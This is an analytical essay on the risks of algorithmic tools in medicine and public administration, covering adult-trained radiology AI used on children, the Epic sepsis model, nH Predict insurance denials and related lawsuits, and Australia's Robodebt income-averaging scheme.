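The American College of Radiology's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* asks for every device's label to state, in standard wording, the ages of the people it was tested on and the ages it is for, with a warning if the device is not cleared for children. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, suggests safety ratings modelled on the age ratings for films and video games. Either would help a buyer, but the radiographer in the British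 example would probably not have seen the label, so the hospital would also have to show on the reading list which scans the software had examined.

Labels have a similar weakness when a tool is used on the intended patients but for a different decision. Some triage tools check scans for a blocked large artery in the brain, a cause of severe stroke, and alert the treating team directly. The American College of Radiology warns that doctors may mistake the alert for a diagnosis, especially when no expert radiologist is available to read the scan. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about the intended use of these tools. The alert saves time by reaching the treating doctor before a radiologist has read the scan, but this also means the doctor might act on the alert alone.

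### How adult software performs on children

A hospital might consider including children in triage if leaving them out can harm them. Whether that is safe depends on the task and the child's age.

Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that applied unmodified adult-trained models to children's images. All but two reported worse performance than in adults. Performance dropped most in detecting lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. One commercial product found 26–39% of the nodules in patients aged 12 to 18, compared with an expected 68–100% in adults. Two other systems were also tested on children. The older one, built on hand-chosen image features, scored 83.9% on adults and 68.4% on children. The newer one, which used deep learning, scored 95.5% on adults and 53.1% on children. A hospital that chose between them by adult results would have picked the one that did worse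 on children.

Accuracy was lowest in very young children. A model that outlines the lungs on chest X-rays was 95.4% accurate in adults and 36.8% accurate in children under two. A commercial chest X-ray tool was 97–99% accurate in adults but 87.5% accurate in children, and 81.5% of its errors were in children aged two or under. Leaving out the youngest children and ignoring the tool's findings of an enlarged heart raised its accuracy to 96.9%, close to the adult figure. A hospital could make both changes without retraining the tool.

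A healthy infant's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a model trained on adult X-rays can wrongly flag it as enlarged, and more adult data will not fix this. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes models that were trained to detect enlarged hearts on four sets of adult X-rays and then tested on healthy children. Below the age of 11, false alarms rose steadily as age fell (a correlation of −0.93), whichever adult set was used for training. Adjusting the images for contrast and quality did not solve the problem.

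Several of these studies compare results from children at one hospital with results from adults elsewhere, so differences in scanners and patients may account for part of the gap. The study of the commercial nodule detector had only 30 patients. None of the 20 studies tested the detection of brain haemorrhage, the subject of the American warning.

*Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Cavallo, Sher and colleagues, including Sammer, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers tested Aidoc's haemorrhage tool, which the FDA has cleared for adults, on 1,996 head scans of patients aged 6 to 17 from 21 sites. Of these scans, 172 showed haemorrhages. The tool found about 162 of them, missed about 10 and raised about 97 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 94.2% and its specificity 94.7%, comparable to its performance in adults. It also found some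 haemorrhages that radiologists had missed.

The true sensitivity may be a little lower. The researchers compared the tool's result with the original radiology report, and three radiologists re-examined a scan only when the two differed. A scan would therefore count as healthy if both the tool and the report had missed a haemorrhage. The study also excluded scans of inadequate quality and all children under six, the age group nearest to the one in which other tools for adults did worst.

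Cavallo and colleagues conclude that hospitals could extend some adult tools to some children after a prospective trial. In the interview with Hall, Sammer asks what would happen to the patients still outside the triage. If a hospital ran the tool on patients aged six and over, flagged teenagers as well as flagged adults would move ahead of a four-year-old in the queue. Accuracy figures don't measure this delay, so the hospital would have to measure how long scans wait in each age group before and after the change.

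### The Epic sepsis model

In the best-known failure of hospital prediction software, the patients were adults and the hospital used the model for its intended purpose. But hospitals had adopted the model without evidence that it worked there.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but the first signs are easily confused with those of other illnesses. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, built a model to warn staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs such as vital signs and laboratory results to produce a score. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital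 chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

The model spread easily because it came with Epic's records software. Hundreds of hospitals that already used Epic turned it on without having to connect a separate product. Epic treated the model's details as proprietary, and few independent researchers had tested it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The researchers used only scores from before its onset. A random patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a random patient who did not 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83% for the same measure.

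At the alert level Michigan used, a score of 6, the results were as follows.

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis developed | 2,552 |
| Sepsis, with an alert beforehand | 843 (sensitivity 33%) |
| Sepsis, with no alert | 1,709 |
| All stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of stays) |
| Share of alerted stays in which sepsis developed | 12% |

Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to examine eight patients to find one who developed sepsis. If they had responded to every alert, they would have had to examine 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. Many of the correct alerts would have added little, because doctors had already acted. The model identified sepsis in only 183 stays where the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

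A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), examined how much the model depended on what doctors already suspected. Orders for antibiotics and tests are part of a patient's record, so a model can score well by picking up signs of a doctor's suspicion. The model scored 62% when the study counted predictions up to the point at which patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the study excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the score fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance. A model can therefore look moderately accurate on past records while giving doctors almost no new information.

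Michigan had switched the alerts off in April 2020, more than a year before it published the first of these results. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. A fever that had earlier suggested a bacterial infection now often came from the virus. The problem extended beyond Michigan. In a study of 24 American hospitals, another group led by Wong found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

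The pandemic does not explain the model's poor validation result at Michigan, because the data came from 2018 and 2019, before the drift began. Staff noticed when the number of alerts jumped, but missed cases were much harder to notice, because a patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks like any other patient who becomes ill unexpectedly.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had left out the tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model. This objection is fair for the number of alerts, which a hospital can reduce by raising the alert level, though the model then misses more cases. Changing the alert level does not affect the 63% figure, which measures how well the model ranks patients. Only a different or retrained model can improve that ranking.

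A trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, gives Epic's defenders better support. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the sepsis warning. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. The trial took place in a single emergency department and tested the warning together with a pharmacist who could act on it, so it does not contradict the Michigan figures. A mediocre forecast may still help if it prompts a second person to get involved in the patient's care.

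Epic redesigned the model in 2022, the health news site STAT reported that October. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training directly addresses the problem of an untested population, but it also means hospitals may be running different versions under the same name, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

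### The case for off-label use

Forbidding hospitals to use a model outside its label would not have stopped them from using the sepsis alert, because they used it as Epic intended. It would also block uses that help patients.

*Beyond prediction*, by Keim-Malpass, Moorman and fellow clinicians at the University of Virginia, describes several such uses. Since 2015 the university's hospital has run CoMET, which estimates how far a patient's risk of sudden deterioration exceeds the usual level. It combines heart and breathing signals with laboratory results, and staff see an updated score every 15 minutes. CoMET is meant to give early warning, but staff also began to use it in ways nobody had planned.

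A 44-year-old man with organ transplants was recovering from septic shock on a ward when his risk score rose to nearly four times the usual level. His doctors checked his antibiotics and found that the organism was resistant to them. The score fell after they changed the drug. A 73-year-old man had a score nearly six times the usual level after a complication of heart surgery. He improved once his doctors removed excess fluid and treated him for pneumonia. His score fell below two, and he went home two days later. Keim-Malpass and colleagues present his case as an example of using the score to judge readiness for discharge.

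In the last example, staff can see the scores of every patient in a unit on one screen. A doctor may use the screen to decide where to begin the morning round, and a charge nurse may use it to divide patients among the nurses or plan the next shift.

These are accounts of successes, and two of the five authors worked for the company that makes CoMET. Nobody counted how often a score misled someone. The first case is close to the intended use, since the model was meant to warn of sepsis and it did. Only treating the later fall in the score as a sign that the new drug was working went beyond the label. In the second case the man was visibly getting better, so the score may have added little. The staffing example includes no outcomes, but it is the least risky, because a nurse who starts with the wrong bed can go on to the next one.

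Keim-Malpass and colleagues oppose using a model trained on one event, such as death within 12 months, as a general alarm for a whole hospital. They learned of the unplanned uses only because they asked staff after installation, and they want hospitals to keep collecting data on such uses and their outcomes.

A ban would more definitely harm children. Makers have little reason to seek paediatric clearance, because the market is small and the review takes longer, a median of 162 days against 134 for other AI devices, according to Contemporary Pediatrics. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, only seven companies, or 1.9% of those counted, had extended a device's original label to children. If hospitals had to wait for a label, they might be unable for years to use AI triage for a ten-year-old with a brain haemorrhage, even though a tool that finds about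 94% of haemorrhages in that age group was already in use on adults.

Under current American law, doctors may choose to use a device off label once the FDA has approved it. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 law review article, acknowledges that off-label prescribing of drugs often benefits patients. It argues that the same may not be true of AI, because doctors are trained to judge drugs but may not know enough about AI to make an informed decision. It calls for binding rules to replace the FDA's voluntary guidance.

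A doctor who prescribes a drug off label usually chooses one patient and watches what happens, whereas a hospital that turns on triage software for children changes the queue for every patient at once, including those the software never examines. No single doctor can see the effect, which is a reason for the hospital to make the decision and run a trial first. The radiology societies' joint statement recommends pilot studies, which can include a silent trial where the software runs on children's scans but staff don't see the results. The hospital can then count what the software would have caught and missed before any child's care depends on it.

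Using a low score to send patients home needs a stricter test than using it to plan a nursing shift. CoMET's developers trained it on hospital patients whom staff were monitoring and treating. A low score may mean that a patient is well, or that treatment is controlling the illness, and much of that treatment ends when the patient goes home. To distinguish these cases, the hospital would have to follow up patients it discharged with low scores and count how many came back.

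## A forecast of nursing-home stays and the denial of insurance cover

Insurers also use forecasts of recovery, and may stop paying on the date a patient is predicted to be well enough to go home. In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, ended payment on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

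Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported Walter's story in a 2023 series, available in full on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They found that a medical director at naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, had cited the 16.6-day forecast while arguing that Walter no longer met Medicare's conditions for cover, so the forecast was part of the stated reasoning in at least her case.

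### What nH Predict forecasts

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, for which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare would. After a three-day hospital stay, that typically includes up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Each of those days costs the insurer money. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home.

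NaviHealth manages this care for several insurers, including Humana and UnitedHealthcare, the largest. UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion.

To run nH Predict, a naviHealth employee enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of about six million past patients and produces a report. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the report estimates the patient's likely improvement, the intensity of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital, the help needed after discharge, where similar patients went next, and the length of stay.

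The estimated stay is based on an average, so many patients will need longer even if the estimate is good. Suppose five similar patients stayed 8, 10, 14, 20 and 33 days. Their average is 17 days, but two of them stayed longer. A nursing home can use that average to plan its beds without any problem, but stopping payment at 17 days would seriously harm the patient who needs 33.

The length of past stays is also an imperfect measure of what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, whose team showed that a forecast of medical costs understated illness in Black patients, told Ross and Herman that people leave nursing homes early because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. A model trained on such stays will forecast short stays for similar people. NaviHealth has published no study of the forecast's accuracy and has not said exactly where its data came from.

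### How a planning aid became a limit

There are good reasons to forecast a discharge date. A family that learns early that a patient will need a wheelchair ramp can have one built in time. Patients generally want to go home, where the risk of infection is lower, and nursing homes used to earn large profits by keeping people longer than necessary. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the reports helped them understand patients' needs, but they objected to how managers used the forecast after UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth.

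According to UnitedHealth Group, care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the stay is still medically necessary. At each review, the coordinator either approves more time or refers the case to a medical director, a physician, who is the only person allowed to deny the extra time. Even by the company's description, the forecast influences when a patient's cover comes into question, though not what the physician decides.

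According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told coordinators in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had forecast. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company measured this across a coordinator's whole caseload, so if ten patients had a combined forecast of 100 days, their stays had to total less than 101 days.

A target for the average stay leaves only a little room for long stays. One coordinator had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the 1% margin about four and a half days. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, described a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Covering those 16 days would use more than three times the coordinator's margin, unless other patients left early. The 2023 target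 did count patients who soon went home or back to hospital, and their short stays would have left some room for longer ones.

A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into why someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. Former coordinators gave a different account. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. The documents show that the target existed, but not how often managers punished people for missing it. One presentation showed that a group of coordinators had risen above 1% by the summer, so they were not following the forecast to the day.

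Coordinators were told in training material to mention the expected discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient. If a nurse objected that someone was not safe to leave, coordinators were to explain that the forecast came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the purpose of such questions was to draw out evidence. The question is fair on the first day, but by the third week a patient may have had a fall or caught pneumonia, which a forecast made on admission cannot account for.

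The physician's review should catch these cases. In 2021 staff in at least two states complained that physicians were ending cover for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the coordinators' recommendations. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document. Automation bias may explain some of the denials, but a target set for staff could produce the same pattern even if every coordinator distrusted the forecast.

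The target would also make nH Predict look more accurate than it is. If payment stops on day 17, many patients will leave around then, and their stays will match the forecast whether or not they have recovered. A fair test would use stays that no insurer had cut short, or follow patients home and count how many fell or returned to hospital.

### The Senate subcommittee's figures

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained denial rates that insurers do not have to report to regulators. The rates are for prior authorisation requests, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve care before it begins. In 2019 UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care, meaning care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility or a long-term hospital after an acute hospital stay. The rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, it rose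 from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022.

These figures count patients whom the insurer refused to admit to a facility, but nH Predict is best known for its part in ending the stays of patients already there, so the figures are weaker evidence against the algorithm than they seem. Whether it also influenced admissions is in dispute. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". The company told the Senate subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. In its 2026 court filing, UnitedHealth Group says that physicians never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorisation, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023. The second statement implies that some coordinators did use it before then.

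UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automation at the same time. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those a person needed to review. Denials rose during the test, which the company attributed in its minutes to reviewers finding evidence that the original review had missed. If that explanation is right, some of the later increase may have come from correct denials.

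Even the date when naviHealth started is uncertain. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began managing some of UnitedHealthcare's post-acute care in July 2019, whereas the subcommittee calls 2022 its first full year of managing admissions to nursing facilities. Most of the increase came a year or more after the earlier date, and the rate was highest in 2022.

The timing makes some innocent explanations less likely. Medicare's admission criteria did not become stricter, and the government temporarily relaxed some of them during the pandemic. CVS, another of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, had a fairly stable denial rate for post-acute care over the same years, which counts against an industry-wide cause. So something probably changed at UnitedHealthcare. To find out whether nH Predict was responsible, researchers would need to compare patients whose reviewers saw its forecast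 with similar patients whose reviewers did not.

A higher denial rate also does not show that patients were harmed. The subcommittee cites research in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did equally well or better. Most such studies, however, use data from 2018 or earlier, before the denial rate rose.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

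Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, on behalf of everyone whose benefits the companies had denied because of nH Predict.

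In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. Both depend on the plan documents, in which UnitedHealthcare promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The case is therefore now about whether people with medical training made the decision to stop paying for Lokken's rehabilitation, not whether Lokken needed more of it.

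UnitedHealth Group's position is that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and that physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on it. No court has ruled on whether this is true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left the question for a later stage of the case and decided only which documents the company had to hand over. They include documents on

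- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- the savings UnitedHealth Group expected when it bought naviHealth;
- the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors;
- the work of the company's internal AI Review Board.

The company also had to name the staff who decided to end cover for 300 members of the proposed class. It does not have to hand over the algorithm's source code, data and rules, which Elkins did not consider relevant to a contract claim. The patients' lawyers may therefore be able to show how staff used the forecast but not to test its accuracy. That may be enough for a claim based on the promise in the plan documents, because even an accurate forecast is not a decision by a physician.

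The patients now have to persuade the court to let them sue as a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for their motion and 4 March 2027 for the company's reply. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027. The proposed class may be hard to define, since it covers only people who lost benefits because of nH Predict. If physicians examined each case on its merits, as the company says, the cases may have too little in common to try together. The staff target could matter a great deal to that question, because it applied to coordinators generally.

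According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, one measure of members' loss is what they overpaid in premiums for a review process they did not get. UnitedHealth Group wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients argue that it is raising this defence too late.

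Other cases are at earlier stages. Humana faces a similar class action over nH Predict. In October 2026, the Texas attorney general was investigating whether UnitedHealth's denials of care broke state law, including the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*).

### The "90% error rate"

Social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, traced the figure to the Lokken complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2023, Potter gives an appeal rate of about 12% and a reversal rate of more than 80%. The table applies both sets of figures to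 a million denials, using 80% as the reversal rate for Medicare Advantage.

| | Lokken complaint | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 2,000 | 120,000 |
| Reversed | 1,800 | 96,000 |
| Upheld | 200 | 24,000 |
| Never appealed | 998,000 | 880,000 |

By the complaint's figures, 1,800 of every million denials, or 0.18%, are known to be wrong. Nobody has examined another 998,000 on appeal. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

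The complaint's 0.2% figure is doubtful. Ross and Herman report that Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation services in 2022. If those were 0.2% of all such decisions, insurers would have made over 113 million decisions in a programme with about 30 million members. The figure may be a share of all members rather than of denials.

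People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the reversal rate is likely to overstate the error rate among all denials. A better estimate comes from checking denials regardless of whether anyone appealed. According to the Senate subcommittee, inspectors from the Department of Health and Human Services checked a sample from 2019 and found that insurers should have approved 13% of the prior authorisation requests they had denied. At that rate, 130,000 of every million denials would be wrong. If the 2023 appeal figures applied to the same denials, appeals would have corrected 96,000 of these errors, and about 4% of the denials that nobody appealed would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because it combines different years and standards of error, but it shows that a reversal rate above 80% is compatible with a much lower overall error rate. The sample covered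 many insurers and kinds of care, and nobody has published a similar check of nH Predict cases.

Appeals can miss errors too. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost her first two appeals after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home. A judge later ordered the insurer to pay the full bill, which had reached almost $40,000. Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee further care either. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and received a third denial a few days after the second. He lost that appeal and his cover, although two of his three denials count as reversed. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day, where doctors treated him for bacterial meningitis.

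Even a complete record of appeals would show only how often the denials were wrong, because an appeal decides whether the patient met Medicare's conditions for cover. Measuring nH Predict's error rate would require comparing its forecasts with the length of stay patients needed.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, another large insurer, is defending a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. The system compares the code for a test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay, and picks out claims that don't match. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors denied these claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in a second, so if the allegation is true, the doctors signed the denials without reviewing the files, and the system's results were in effect implemented automatically.

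Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for routine claims and is used only after patients have been treated. A wrong denial therefore leaves the patient with a bill, whereas a wrong nH Predict denial can end ongoing treatment. Matching codes also takes less judgment than deciding whether an elderly patient can safely go home. A short review might be adequate if the list of accepted diagnoses is right, but Cigna would have to show that it is.

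The allegation against Cigna is easier to test because computer logs can show how long a doctor spent on each claim, but not how much weight a naviHealth physician gave to a forecast. Similarly, a Wisconsin appeal court could not tell how much a judge had relied on a COMPAS score.

### Medicare's rule and the WISeR trial

Since January 2024, Medicare has required private plans to decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told Ross and Herman that a plan may use software to help predict a length of stay but cannot end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. A federal judge had already applied this principle in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), ruling that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual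 assessment of their need for physical therapy and that insurers acting for Medicare could not rely on blanket rules.

The word "alone" limits the rule considerably. UnitedHealth Group already says that a physician assesses every patient before a denial, and the rule does not forbid setting staff a target based on the forecast. The Senate subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how plans should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing the reviewer. It recommended that plans disclose how they use predictive tools, and that the committees overseeing their reviews write rules to protect reviewers' independence. CMS had earlier declined to make plans report which software they used in a decision, because it judged that the effort would outweigh the benefit.

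The figures CMS collected were also too broad to reveal a problem, because plans had to report only totals across all services. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, but its rate for all prior authorisation requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, because post-acute care makes up a small part of the total. In August 2024 CMS proposed to collect data for each type of service, which would have made the increase visible.

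Potter puts the number of prior authorisation requests in traditional Medicare in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, that extends prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. In six states, technology companies use AI to help screen requests for a short list of treatments, such as skin substitutes for wounds and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Nursing-home stays are not on the list, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

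CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, subject to measures of quality. This gives them a reason to refuse care, as a fixed payment per member does for a Medicare Advantage insurer. A clinician's signature offers limited protection if the clinician's employer sets savings targets. As in the Lokken figures, most refusals would go unexamined if CMS only counted reversals on appeal. CMS could learn more by having independent clinicians recheck a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

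## Welfare debts and fraud findings issued without a caseworker: Robodebt and MiDAS

UnitedHealth and Cigna still required a physician to sign each denial, but two government agencies let software issue decisions without requiring staff approval. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services pursued hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients for debts under a scheme now known as Robodebt. In its main phase, software calculated the debts and sent the notices. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who had committed benefit fraud, mostly without staff looking at the case.

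Robodebt and MiDAS applied human-written rules to wage records, and neither was a learned model. The effect of removing human review is therefore easier to see, because anyone can check Robodebt's main rule by hand. A caseworker who opened a file and asked a few questions could often have found that the result was wrong, and why. With a learned model, it is harder to tell whether a reviewer would have caught the error.

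### From choosing files to raising debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for a few weeks gets help in those weeks. Recipients report their earnings to the department, and employers tell the tax office what they have paid their employees. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel witnesses, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the report's overview, which describes the process before Robodebt. Each year officers took about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required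 the employer to provide more specific payment details. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

The tax figures suited this purpose because they just had to show which files were worth opening. But employers were required to report only the financial year in which someone worked, so the figures could not show what that person had earned in a given fortnight.

Under Robodebt the department treated the same figures as evidence of a debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the automated process, which ran roughly as follows:

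1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare each fortnight's share with the income the person reported for that fortnight.
4. Where the share is higher, invite the person to provide evidence that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to do so, demand repayment of the benefit that the extra income would have ruled out.

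Suresh and Guttag write a decision as h(f(x), z), where z is all relevant information that is not in the data. The officer had previously supplied this information. The department now expected the recipient to supply it, often several years after the event, and treated a failure to answer as agreement.

The department ran pilots and a manual version in 2015. Staff handled these cases, but they already relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. The department began a limited release of the online system in July 2016 and the full release in September, without properly evaluating the earlier versions. After contacting about 1,000 recipients in the last part of the trial, it began sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of people its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

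### A false debt from correct figures

Averaging can create a debt even if everyone has reported the right amount. Suppose a person earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other half. In this simplified example, which doesn't use the actual Australian rates, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

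| | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,300 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $650 | $650 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due according to averaged earnings | none claimed | $275 |
| False debt per fortnight | $0 | $275 |

Total earnings are $16,900, or an average of $650 over 26 fortnights. The first $100 each fortnight doesn't reduce the benefit, so the system would cut the benefit by half of the remaining $550, or $275. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt is $3,575. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $3,932.50.

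If the employer had reported the job's dates correctly, the system could have spread the $16,900 over the 13 fortnights worked and found no debt. Whether the system found a debt could therefore depend on how an employer had filled in a form years earlier.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose someone is on benefit all year and earns $200 a fortnight for half the year without telling the department. At the same simplified rates, the benefit should have been $50 lower in each of those 13 fortnights, so the person owes $650. Averaged over the year, the income is $100 a fortnight, which is within the free amount, so the system would calculate no debt.

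Many recipients have irregular earnings, which is often why they need the benefit. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging makes a student who works through the long holiday and studies for the rest of the year look like someone with a steady part-time job.

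### Treating silence as agreement

The department's invitation to respond was supposed to prevent such debts, but only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department. It sent letters to the postal addresses or online accounts in its records, and many former recipients had moved or no longer checked those accounts. Anyone who never saw the letter could not dispute the figures, so the system averaged their income.

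Responding to the letter did not always help. It asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount earned, and many did because the yearly total was correct, with no warning that the system would then average it. Others no longer had the evidence, because the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and the reviews went back about five years. The department also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

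By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The software also sometimes wrongly deleted income that people had declared, and it double-counted wages when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. An officer who saw the same wages listed twice would have had good reason to ask about them. According to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase.

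Adding staff later did not solve the problem. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to handle enquiries. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, guidance from Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, lists two versions of the programme after the online one. Averaging continued until November 2019. Staff who must apply an unlawful rule cannot provide full human review, because they lack the authority to reject the result.

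### Legal advice and other warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the idea in late 2014. They advised that the law required the department to consider actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. A memo to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. The version that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

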